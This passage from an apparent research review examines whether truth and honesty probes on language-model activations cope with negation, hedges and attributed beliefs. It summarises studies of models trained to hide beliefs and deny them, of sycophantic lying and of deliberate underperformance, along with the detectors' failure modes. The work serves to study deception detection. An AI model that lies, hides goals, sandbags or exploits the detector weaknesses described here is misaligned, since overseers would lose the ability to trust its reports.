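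If the second classifier had learned to treat "0% certain" as a rejection, its accuracy there should have fallen well below 50%, but it stayed at 50.6%. Its accuracy on its training statements was between 64% and 77%. Much of what it learned from the training openings therefore didn't carry over to new openings and topics.

Accuracy also cannot distinguish between two possible effects of a hedge. Suppose "I am 70% certain that" lowers the score of every statement by the same amount. Many true statements would fall below the cut-off and accuracy would approach 50%, but true statements would still rank above false ones, so the AUROC would not change. If the hedge instead erased the information about truth, both measures would fall. Fajardo reports only accuracy, so the results fit either explanation.

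The classifier was weak even on plain statements, with an average accuracy of 59% to 67% depending on the layer, so its results are a poor basis for conclusions about stronger probes. The project mainly shows that a simple and important experiment still needs to be done properly.

### A direction for the model's own hedging

Much more research concerns the hedges that models write themselves. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in a model's answers. Verbal uncertainty is the doubt that the wording conveys. For an answer U to a question C, they define it as

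verbal uncertainty = 1 − P(claim | U, C),

where P is the probability that a listener would give the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" has a higher verbal uncertainty than "Bournemouth". In practice, another language model estimates it.

Semantic uncertainty is how much the meaning of the answer varies when the model answers the same question several times. It is measured by grouping the answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups.

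They then looked for verbal uncertainty in the activations of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of each question, they subtracted the average activation for questions with confident answers from the average for questions with hedged answers. In the middle and later layers, this gave similar directions for three sets of trivia questions. Adding the direction to the activations made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less.

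The two kinds of uncertainty often didn't match. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correlation between them was 0.59, 0.38 and 0.05 on the three sets. Part of the mismatch comes from how uncertainty is measured. If a model answers "I don't know" every time, its answers all mean the same thing, so the entropy is low although the verbal uncertainty is high. Llama declined to answer 43% of the questions in the set where the correlation was 0.05. But it also gave many confident wrong answers to questions on which its answers varied widely, and the measurement can't explain those.

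Ji and colleagues used the direction to make the model hedge more when its semantic uncertainty was high. Averaged over the three sets, Llama's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. Correct answers also fell, from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%.

Other evidence also indicates that a model's hedges predict its errors poorly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, both in full and with the main subject removed. The models' unprompted hedges predicted which answers were wrong with an AUROC of 0.56, and 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge.

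The low AUROC is mostly due to how rarely the models hedged. They hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. If we only record whether an answer contains a hedge, the AUROC is

0.5 + (0.247 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.568.

Hedges are informative, since hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%. But most of the wrong answers were unhedged, so using hedges as labels for a model's uncertainty would mark most of its errors as confident.

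Ji and colleagues measured their direction at the end of a question, before the model had written anything, so it reflects how the model is about to answer. It may or may not be active at the end of a hedged sentence that the model reads, such as "The patient may have pneumonia". It is also probably not the direction that a truth probe uses, given the mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy probes that *Not One Belief* reviews.

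### Certainty as the default

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, come closer to studying hedges that depend on a text. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, short stories such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil must be in the blue box. If it rules out only white, the claim that the pencil is in the blue box is a "neither" statement, which the story neither establishes nor rules out, and the right answer is that it might be there.

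When the story left the answer open, the model was too certain in 14% of cases if it answered in its own words and in 27% if it could say "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5, the only rating counted as certain, in 80% of cases.

The researchers used transcoders, which break down the computation of a model's MLPs into learned features. They looked for features that were more active in one kind of story and made "is" or "might" more likely as the next word. Certainty came from many features that were active in both kinds of story, rather than from a small set of its own. Uncertainty depended on a few features that overrode this default.

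Suppressing the 20 main uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the 20 main certainty features had no effect on answers that expressed certainty. Boosting the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 overconfident answers. It also changed 30 of 82 wrong answers to "I don't know" in the second format, but corrected only one of 241 confidence ratings. The features therefore affect more than the word "might", but don't control every way of expressing doubt.

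This is some of the best evidence that a model's activations can indicate that a text leaves a claim open. But it comes from one small model without step-by-step reasoning, and the stories list every possible box, whereas ordinary notes don't list every possible disease. The method also selected features that influence the model's answer, so those features may not respond when the model merely reads "The pencil might be in the blue box".

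If uncertainty works as an override in other models too, a truth probe might give hedged claims about the same score as plain ones when the override is weak. Nobody has tested this prediction.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, divide uncertainty by source: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence, and a general category for the rest. They built a direction for each category by calculating which changes in a middle layer would make words that express doubt or certainty more likely in the output. In a preliminary check, they compared prompts that created each kind of uncertainty without naming it. Activation differences for conflicting evidence promoted words such as "controversial", while those for missing information promoted "cannot" and "unable".

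A distinction like this would help with clinical notes, where "possible pneumonia" could mean that a test result is missing or that two results disagree. The check suggests that models represent the difference. The method forces the final four directions to be at right angles to each other, so they are not further evidence of it. Braun and colleagues also applied them mainly to reasoning that models write, not to hedged text that models read.

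### Is the event plausible, and how good is the evidence?

Apart from how much confidence a writer expresses, claims differ in how plausible they are. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied sentences about four kinds of event. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, and chilling it with fire is impossible. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, because the sentence makes no sense.

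For each pair of categories, they took matching sentences, subtracted one activation from the other at the final full stop, and averaged the differences. They call this average a modal difference vector, and it is built in the same way and at the same token as a mean-difference truth probe. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked which sentence's activation lay further along the vector.

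In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors distinguished the categories at least as well as sentence probability did. This was also true for harder pairs, some of which used the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Coarse distinctions appeared in smaller models, earlier layers and earlier stages of training. The vectors separated inconceivable events from the rest first, and improbable events from impossible ones last.

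These sentences contain no hedges, so the vectors measure the plausibility of an event, not the writer's commitment to it. The two can conflict, as in "Someone may have chilled the drink with fire," which presents an impossible event as possible. A probe that gave this sentence a low score could be responding to "may" or to the impossible event, so a fair test of hedges would have to vary one while keeping the other fixed.

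Some evidence suggests that plausibility and hedging are connected. Mazzaccara and colleagues boosted their uncertainty features while Qwen3-4B answered questions about probable and improbable events. The answers became less certain for both, but the effect was larger for improbable events and grew with the size of the boost. For example, the model's answer about whether someone could chop a carrot with a sword changed from certainly possible to unusual and impractical.

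In medicine, a hedge should also reflect the strength of the evidence. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested whether activations contain this information, using 20,611 medical claims with one of four evidence grades, from high to very low. A linear probe on the activation at the last token of each claim, applied to 22 open models, distinguished the grades with a median AUROC of 0.718. When asked for the grade, the models were right only about 22% of the time.

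The study compares this with the probes' median accuracy of about 47%, but the gap is partly misleading because the probes had learned from the training data how common each grade was, and the models hadn't. Answering "low" every time would be right 48.5% of the time, since 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had that grade. Rank correlation with the true grades is a fairer comparison. It was 0.34 for the probes' scores and about −0.03 for the grades that models stated without examples.

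The probes were probably not measuring an understanding of evidence either. The smallest model gave the best result, and the signal came largely from the wording of the claims and didn't transfer to other topics or grading systems. Most grades were also tied to particular sources. For example, nearly all the "very low" claims came from a database of trial reports. A probe could therefore do fairly well by recognizing the style of the source. The signal was distinct from factual truth, which is a reason not to treat a truth probe's score as a measure of how well supported a claim is.

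### When rewriting removes the doubt

A hedge can be present in a vector and still not affect what a system does. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied AI agents whose memory software uses a language model to turn conversations into short stored facts. The test claims were about Alice, a fictional employee whom the memory presented as an administrator, although she was only allowed to view files.

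Kwon first examined the vectors that such software uses to search its memory. A small text-embedding model produces one vector for each whole sentence, so these vectors are not the language model's activations. A linear probe separated hedged from confident sentences perfectly. The test sentences had new names but apparently no new hedges, so the probe may only have had to recognize words such as "probably".

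Hedges barely affected the search. Software of this kind looks for memories whose vectors have a high cosine with the query. The cosine between "Alice's clearance is admin" and versions with "probably" or "reportedly" was 0.91 or 0.92, about the same as for a confident paraphrase (0.90) and higher than for a denial (0.78).

Two memory products then rewrote casual remarks about Alice as confident facts in every test. The five remarks, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday," contained hardly any doubt. Although Kwon describes the rewriting as the removal of hedges, it mostly removed the informal setting and the speaker.

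A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used real hedges with 12 different names. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned "rumor has it" claims into plain facts in 11 of 12 cases. It also removed the speaker from all 12 attributed claims. With explicit instructions to keep hedges, the share of requests that an agent wrongly granted after receiving a rumour fell from 0.45 to 0.10.

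Kwon also put different wordings into the prompt without any rewriting and asked models to decide on requests for access. The table shows the share of requests they wrongly granted. The figure for a plain assertion is 0.81 for all five models because it depends on the mix of requests.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
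| Plain assertion | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Probably", "may" or "might" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| "Unverified" and similar | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Hearsay (average of three phrases) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| "Reportedly" alone | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The models responded strongly to "probably" but treated claims with "reportedly" almost as plain facts. GPT-5.4, a newer model, did better, wrongly granting only 5% of requests based on hearsay. Untrained annotators of news text also tended to accept reported events as facts, so the models may have learned a common habit of readers.

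Models can make the same decision for different reasons. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama granted access to someone who was "reportedly" an administrator, their explanations never addressed the word. Claude Sonnet also granted access, but its explanations noted the weak basis for the claim in 18 of 19 cases. A probe that correctly detected the hedge in Sonnet's activations would still fail to predict its decision.

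### Who believes the claim?

"I believe that Paris is in Germany" is true if the speaker believes it, even though the belief is false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that language models have trouble acknowledging false beliefs, especially when the user expresses them in the first person. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) examined how much this depends on wording. They combined 1,000 claims, half of them false, with 18 expressions of belief or doubt, and tested 10 open models on the combinations. After a statement such as "I believe that X", the model had to answer "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true.

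With "believe", the models' accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points for "vaguely remember" and 49 for "am certain", so it doesn't simply follow the strength of the belief. With "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

All these gaps would arise if the models judged X instead of answering the question. When X is true, they would then answer "yes" to "Do I believe that X?", which is right, and "no" to "Do I seriously doubt that X?", which is wrong. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. In the sample that Nguyen and Salim examined, the models checked whether the claim was true in 43% of the responses. For false claims, only 25% of these responses were right, compared with 76% of the others.

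The researchers tested whether fact-checking was the cause by adding an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table shows the percentage accuracy on false claims.

| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose or am certain | 48.3 | 37.2 | 80.7 |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4 | 25.0 | 62.0 |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0 | 36.0 | 81.5 |
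| Seriously doubt | 69.1 | 61.2 | 80.6 |

The models could therefore mostly report the user's belief, but they often answered a different question. "Do I believe that X?" is also an odd question to ask right after saying "I believe that X", and a model might reasonably treat it as a request to check whether X is true.

For attributed claims, this suggests that a truth probe could track the embedded claim even when the sentence is about someone's state of mind. A few studies of activations address the difference between belief and truth more directly. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories, each followed by a statement, and trained linear probes on single attention heads to predict whether the statement was true according to the main character and according to an observer who knew the whole story. Probes on some heads accurately predicted the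 observer's view but not the character's.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* studied claims that people once believed but that are now known to be false. A probe that separated these from claims that were false even by the standards of the time was almost at right angles to the truth probe. This suggests that a model can represent "people believed this" separately from "this is true", and that a truth probe need not mix the two.

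Other people's assertions can still influence the truth signal. In *Not One Belief*, two language models worked together in a dialogue, and an assertion by one shifted the other's internal representation of whether the claim was true. A conversation partner's assertion gives a model some reason to update, unlike an outdated belief about the world. "Ann says Paris is in Germany" may or may not shift the signal, depending on whether the model treats Ann as a source of information or as the subject of the sentence.

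Nguyen and Salim also found evidence linking the confusion between belief and truth to attention. In nine of the ten models, the last token of the prompt attended more to a false claim when the model went on to answer wrongly. When they reduced the attention from the answer to the claim, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging whether such claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other models improved little or not at all.

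## Do honesty features cope with denials and hedges?

A truth probe scores a statement regardless of who makes it, while an honesty feature should show whether a model is saying something it believes to be false. A model that believes Paris is in Italy and says so makes a false statement without lying.

Researchers can also use a truth probe as a lie detector by applying it to a model's own answers, as with TTPD. If the probe classifies an answer as false, the model may be lying. This only works if the probe can handle the answer's wording, including denials, since many lies take that form.

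*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of lie detectors, defines a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) look for "knowing falsehoods", which only require the model to believe that its statement is false. They deliberately leave out statements that are true but misleading.

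### How researchers find an honesty feature

The usual method contrasts honest and dishonest prompts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the steps:

1. Take a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Insert it as the model's reply twice, once after a prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one.
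3. Save the activations at each token of the reply except the last five, so that the text breaks off at a point like "The blue whale is the".
4. Train a logistic classifier to tell which prompt came first.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a probe for Llama-3.3-70B on pairs of replies that contain the same words but follow different instructions. The replies break off before the claim becomes true or false, so the probe can only learn how the instruction changed the activations. Its scores were much lower on ordinary chat than on honest replies in scenarios about deception, so it may partly detect deception as a topic.

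Another method uses the features learned by a sparse autoencoder. A researcher looks for features that are active when the model lies, reads the texts that activate them most, and labels them. The label is a guess based on examples, and a feature labelled "deception" might also respond to a novel about a con artist. A probe that Apollo Research trained on sparse autoencoder features did somewhat worse on every test than one trained on raw activations.

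A probe that seems to detect lies may only be detecting which instruction the model was given. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) inserted replies that gave no answer, so none of them could be a lie, and probes still separated the honest instruction from the dishonest one.

The same study found a close parallel to the problem with "not". Its probes were trained on replies to an ally, where the true answer and the answer prescribed by the model's role are the same. In the other role, the probes tracked the true answer in the middle layers but gave inverted results in later ones. The prescribed answer behaves like t_P here because it agrees with the truth in one role and opposes it in the other.

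### Four replies from the same model

Suppose a model knows where Paris is but never learned where Bokaro is.

| Reply | Type | Is the sentence true? | Does the model believe it? | Ideal honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Italy | True denial | Yes | Yes | Honest |
| Paris is not in France | False denial | No | No | Lying |
| Bokaro may be in India | Sincere hedge | Yes | Yes | Honest |
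| Paris may be in Italy | Misleading hedge | Depends on whose information counts | Not if "may" refers to its own information | Misleading, and a lie on some readings |

If a truth probe scores false negated statements above true ones, a lie detector built on it will label the model as lying in the first row and honest in the second. An honesty feature might avoid this error, since detecting honesty doesn't require determining whether the sentence is true. But if its training examples contained few honest denials, it might treat denial itself as a sign of lying.

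Hedges cause a different problem. A probe that scores the embedded claim would flag "Paris may be in Italy", because Paris isn't in Italy. It would miss "Paris may be in France, but I'm not certain", which casts doubt on something the model knows. The second reply is easier to call a lie, because "I'm not certain" is a false statement about the model itself. The model has no basis for judging the claim in the sincere hedge about Bokaro, so an ordinary truth probe could give that claim a low score and raise a false alarm.

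### When a probe contradicts an honest answer

Some early papers took it as a sign of deception when a probe was right and the model's answer was wrong. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined such disagreements in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and sorted them into three kinds:

- **Confabulation:** the answer is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
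- **Heterogeneity:** the probe and the answers do well on different questions.
- **"Deception":** the probe is confidently right and the answer is confidently wrong.

Liu and colleagues kept the word "deception" to match earlier work, without claiming that the models meant to deceive anyone. The confident contradictions it describes were rare on two of their three sets of questions and common only on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. GPT-J's answers on CREAK were right 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and they suspect that a better prompt would have changed this result.

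On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%. GPT-J's answers therefore contained correct information that the probe had missed, which wouldn't happen if the answers were just a distorted version of what the probe could read.

Negation can cause the same kind of disagreement, as it did in Laubrock's tests on negated city statements. Those tests gave the models no incentive to mislead anyone.

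### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth or lying work on others, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its statements cover definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Fictional statements are judged within their story, so "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true.

Two more datasets involve lying. In the sycophantic lying dataset, the model first answers a science question without any hints. A user with impressive credentials who prefers a particular answer then asks the same question. If the model switches to the user's answer, this counts as a lie. In the "expectation-inverted" lying dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so true statements count as lies.

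| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one kind | The same kind | Above 0.95 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | About 0.55 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All kinds together | Each kind | About as high as the best single probe |

Probes trained on one kind of truth worked well on the other four. The labels partly explain the 0.28 result, because a probe that learns literal truth from the expectation-inverted set learns it with the sign reversed.

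The labels of the expectation-inverted set are debatable. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, a true statement isn't a lie just because someone asked for a false one. In a similar case, Natarajan and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the role of a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The standard honesty probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, perhaps because the role called for a lie. Natarajan and colleagues count this as an error, but it would be correct under the expectation-inverted set's labels. On the set of questions that included this one, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, while the best of their more specialized probes, trained on prompts about lying under pressure, reached 0.697.

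The strong results from joint training show that one linear probe can handle very different kinds of truth and lying if it is trained on all of them. These results don't show that it will handle a kind it wasn't trained on, and *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* warns that new types of deception may evade even broadly trained detectors.

True denials are largely missing from the data. For four of the five kinds of truth, a language model wrote true claims and then made each one false by adding "not" or "no", changing a number or swapping in wrong information. A typical example is "Gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit around the Sun". In such data, "not" is mostly a sign of falsehood. A probe could gain accuracy by lowering its score whenever a claim contains "not", and would then score "Paris is not in Italy" too low. The ethical statements are an exception, because "This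 is not wrong" is sometimes the right answer. The study reports no separate results for true denials, so the low scores for them remain a prediction.

### Can a detector tell a false denial from a true one?

Cooney and colleagues come closer to testing this. They further trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked. One model treats the user as a woman. It uses feminine grammar when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies having any information about the user's gender when asked. In its written reasoning, which the user doesn't see, it acknowledges having this information.

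The researchers also asked about things the models don't know or do, such as whether they know the user's hair colour. An honest reply to such a question is also a denial, so the test mostly compares false denials with true ones, and a detector can't succeed just by reacting to "no".

They made 13 of these models because they doubted that earlier ones were really lying. A model trained to deny something may have learned the denial as a reflex or come to believe it. They therefore kept only false denials in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked that the belief affected other tasks. The models with a belief about gender acted on it in 60% of new situations with the older version of Qwen and 78% with the newer one.

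The evaluation covers three detectors that use activations or probabilities:

- The **Apollo probe** learns from honest and dishonest prompts.
- The **"Did you lie?" probe** asks the model whether it lied and reads the activation at its yes or no.
- The **unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-no questions about other things and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

The table gives median scores on lies that models were prompted to tell and on lies that resulted from training. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies correctly identified as honest, so random guessing gives 0.5.

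| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo probe still ranked most false denials above true ones (AUROC 0.75), although its balanced accuracy was close to chance. The difference is explained by the cut-off, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. If denials as a group score higher or lower than ordinary chat, this cut-off flags nearly all of them or nearly none, and balanced accuracy falls to about 0.5 either way. The extra training could also have shifted the scores.

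Training does not fully explain the drop, because the Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier also did poorly when a prompt made ordinary models hide a belief about the user's gender. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Its training data came from models that told the truth, lied and confessed, or lied and denied it, so the data included both true and false denials. That may have helped, although the probes differ in other ways too.

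A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in that reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues later got better results on seven of these hidden behaviours and one they added. They trained larger probes, which combine several layers and tokens, on about 153,000 conversations. Many of these end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", where "Yes" is sometimes honest and sometimes a lie, as is "No". At test time, they asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the two possible answers.

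The main probe separated false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.91, but with false alarms limited to 2%, it caught a median of only 40% of the lies. The models' own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" worked about as well, with the same median AUROC and 39% of lies caught, so for these denials the probe added little to asking the models directly.

The best-controlled comparison uses a model built to secretly promote a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers but not to free users. The model denies this to both groups, so its denials are false for business customers and true for free users. Only one line of the prompt identifies the type of customer. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 2% of the true ones. Among free users, however, true denials about Bird Labs tended to score as more dishonest than true denials about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745.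 Part of the score may therefore reflect the topic, or a trace of the hidden goal.

Detectors can also learn to treat certain denials as suspicious. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole language models to report lies. AUROC rose to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on others. Training on false claims of inability in one task helped the detector catch deliberate underperformance in chess. This suggests that it had learned what such claims look like, so it might also flag an honest "I can't do that" as a lie.

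Honesty probes may also be biased against negative answers. In one informal test, a probe on Mistral-7B reacted to a forced "No" after the question "Do you like dogs?" but not to a forced "Yes". A single question about a model's tastes is weak evidence, and none of the larger studies reports separate scores for honest and dishonest replies with and without negation.

### Hedges that mislead

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested truth probes on replies that mislead without being false. Asked how a manta ray moves, a model could say that the ray swims, uses flying, or "appears to fly". The last reply is a hedge that suggests something false. Other replies mislead without a hedge. For example, a model could answer a question about Broadcom's industry with the fact that the company originally made LEDs.

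Berger trained one set of probes on standalone statements and another on the same statements presented as answers to questions. The table shows the percentage of replies to 97 questions that each probe classified as false.

| Model and training format | Lies | Misleading replies | Honest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements | 83.5 | 53.6 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dialogues | 83.5 | 74.2 | 7.2 |
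| Gemma-2-9B, statements | 83.5 | 47.4 | 17.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B, dialogues | 80.4 | 63.9 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-7B, statements | 79.4 | 56.7 | 27.8 |
| Mistral-7B, dialogues | 64.9 | 82.5 | 18.6 |

The probes trained on statements caught far fewer misleading replies than lies. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap in Llama and Gemma and reversed it in Mistral, whose probes were only 61% to 66% accurate on ordinary statements.

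A reply about LEDs doesn't answer the question about Broadcom's industry, so the dialogue probes may have detected the mismatch rather than deception. If so, they might also flag a sincere "I'm not sure", which doesn't answer the question either. Berger didn't test this on sincere hedges or report separate results for misleading ones. Berger also recorded the activations while the models were only reading these replies, with no instruction to deceive. The results therefore concern how truth probes handle misleading text and don't show what happens inside a model that is trying to mislead.

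Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe for evasion on replies from a model that had been told either to evade a question or not to, and it scored an AUROC of 0.999. But the two groups of replies followed different instructions, and a probe can detect that difference without recognizing evasion. Many of their other probes also did well on the same test.

No study appears to have scored an honesty feature on sincere and misleading hedges with the same wording, so how well these features cope with hedges is untested. Existing research suggests comparing the verbal uncertainty direction that Ji and colleagues found, which reflects how much doubt a model is about to express, with probes that estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A strong hedge on an answer that the probes rate as likely to be right would be suspicious. It wouldn't prove an intent to mislead, though, because models also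 hedge by default, and the doubt they express often doesn't match their internal uncertainty in ordinary answers.

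## How can a probe be tested on negation, absence and hedging?

A useful test of a truth probe changes one feature of a sentence at a time and reports a separate score for each kind of sentence. With only an overall score, a probe that labels every negated sentence backwards can look merely mediocre. An overall score also can't show whether the probe responds to the meaning of "not" or only to the word's presence.

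Negation is the easiest to test first because the correct labels are clear. For hedges and omissions, the researcher first has to decide what the correct label is and, for claims about a patient, supply a text that determines it.

### Four versions of every fact

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses four versions of each fact, covering every combination of true or false and affirmative or negated. For insulin, they could be "Insulin treats diabetes" (true), "Insulin treats asthma" (false), "Insulin does not treat asthma" (true) and "Insulin does not treat diabetes" (false).

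Swapping the endings of two true sentences is a useful way to make false ones. For example, "Salbutamol treats asthma" and "Insulin treats diabetes" become "Salbutamol treats diabetes" and "Insulin treats asthma". Each drug and each disease then appears equally often in true and false sentences, so a probe can't infer the label from a single name. The researcher should keep all the sentences from a swap, including their negations, together in either the training set or the test set. If "Insulin treats diabetes" is in one and "Insulin does not treat diabetes" is in the other, a probe could do well or badly just by recognizing the combination of names.

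At every layer, the researcher then trains one probe on plain statements, one on negated statements and one on an equal mixture, and tests each on both kinds. All three need the same number of training sentences, so that any advantage of the mixture can't be due to more data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, models told an ally the truth and lied to a rival. At the final layer of one model, probes trained only on replies to the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on replies to the rival, while probes trained on both sets of replies scored 1.000. But the probes trained on both had about twice as many training examples, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the mixture.

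The mixed probe is still needed to interpret a failure. If a plain-trained probe inverts but a mixed probe works on the same activations, the information is still there.

### Which true statements beat which false ones?

An AUROC compares true statements with false ones. With two polarities, there are two groups of true statements and two of false ones, so pairing each true group with each false group gives four AUROCs. If the four groups are equally large, the overall AUROC is the average of these four. The table shows what four idealized probes would score.

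| Comparison | Detects truth | Detects truth of the embedded claim | Treats "not" as a sign of falsehood | Detects truth but scores all denials too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True plain against false plain | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True negated against false negated | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| True plain against false negated | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| True negated against false plain | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All statements together | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

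The two middle probes have the same overall score, although one ignores "not" and the other responds only to it. The comparisons in the last row before the total are the most often neglected. A probe can rank plain and negated statements perfectly when each group is tested alone, yet score the true statement "Insulin does not treat asthma" below the false statement "Insulin treats asthma". Such a probe would wrongly flag honest denials in a conversation with both kinds of sentence.

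Results should cover every layer, because the best layer for one task may be wrong for another. Researchers often choose the layer with the highest ratio of variation between true and false statements to variation within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks.

Searching many layers also makes lucky results more likely. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* estimated this effect by shuffling the labels of 45 pairs of statements, which removes any real connection with truth. The shuffled labels still produced an average AUROC of 0.588, and one shuffle in 20 exceeded 0.664. The real labels produced 0.938, far above both figures, but a score of 0.65 from a similar search would be weak evidence of a connection with truth.

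Once trained, the probe should stay fixed for all tests. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on one prompt and another trained on a rewording of it both classified replies to the ally perfectly, but on the same set of replies to the rival, the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080. A researcher who retrained the probe for each new kind of sentence could therefore mistake a difference between probes for a difference in how the model represents the sentences.

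### "No evidence of pneumonia" needs a patient

"Insulin does not treat asthma" is true whoever says it, and a model can learn this in training. "No evidence of pneumonia" has no truth value on its own, because it doesn't identify a patient or an examination. A researcher who labels it "true" because it came from a real note is labelling its source, and a probe trained on such labels can learn at most where a sentence came from.

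Supplying the record fixes this. The researcher can build the test items as follows:

1. Write a short note about an invented patient, so that the model can't know the answer from training.
2. Make four versions that differ in one sentence. One version reports pneumonia, one reports no evidence of it, one calls it possible, and one has a sentence of similar length about something else.
3. After each version, add the same claim: "According to this note, the patient has pneumonia."
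4. Record the activation at the final full stop.
5. Repeat with other findings, making each one present, absent, possible and unmentioned equally often.

The expected labels are true, false, neither and neither. Since the final claim never changes, any difference in its score must come from the note. The phrase "according to this note" means that the note determines the answer, even if an X-ray missed the disease.

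A researcher can grade a three-label probe directly and test a two-label probe by how it ranks notes. For the two-label probe, the researcher can calculate one AUROC for notes that report pneumonia against notes that don't mention it, and another for notes that don't mention it against notes that deny it. If the first is close to 1 and the second close to 0.5, the probe scores omissions like denials.

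A poor result may be due to the model rather than the probe, so it helps to check first that the model can do the task. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) gave models short texts about events and asked whether a claim was true, false or undetermined. The study divides this task into two steps, matching the claim to an event in the text and then comparing their polarities. Of seven open models of similar size, three were over 85% accurate on all the tests. The other four stayed below 60% when the events didn't match, which is the case closest to an unmentioned symptom. A probe on one of those four could fail because the model never inferred that the text leaves the claim open.

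### Items for the clinical categories

The same method applies to the other clinical categories. If every sentence with "mother" had the label "neither", the probe could succeed by detecting that word, so each item needs a partner with the same cue and a different label.

| Category | Sentence in the note | Claim about the patient | Label | Partner with the same cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-negation | No increase in the pleural effusion | Has a pleural effusion | True | No pleural effusion (false) |
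| Scope over two findings | Denies chest pain but has a cough | Has a cough | True | Denies chest pain or cough (false) |
| Double negation | It is not true that the patient has no fever | Has a fever | True | It is not true that the patient has a fever (false) |
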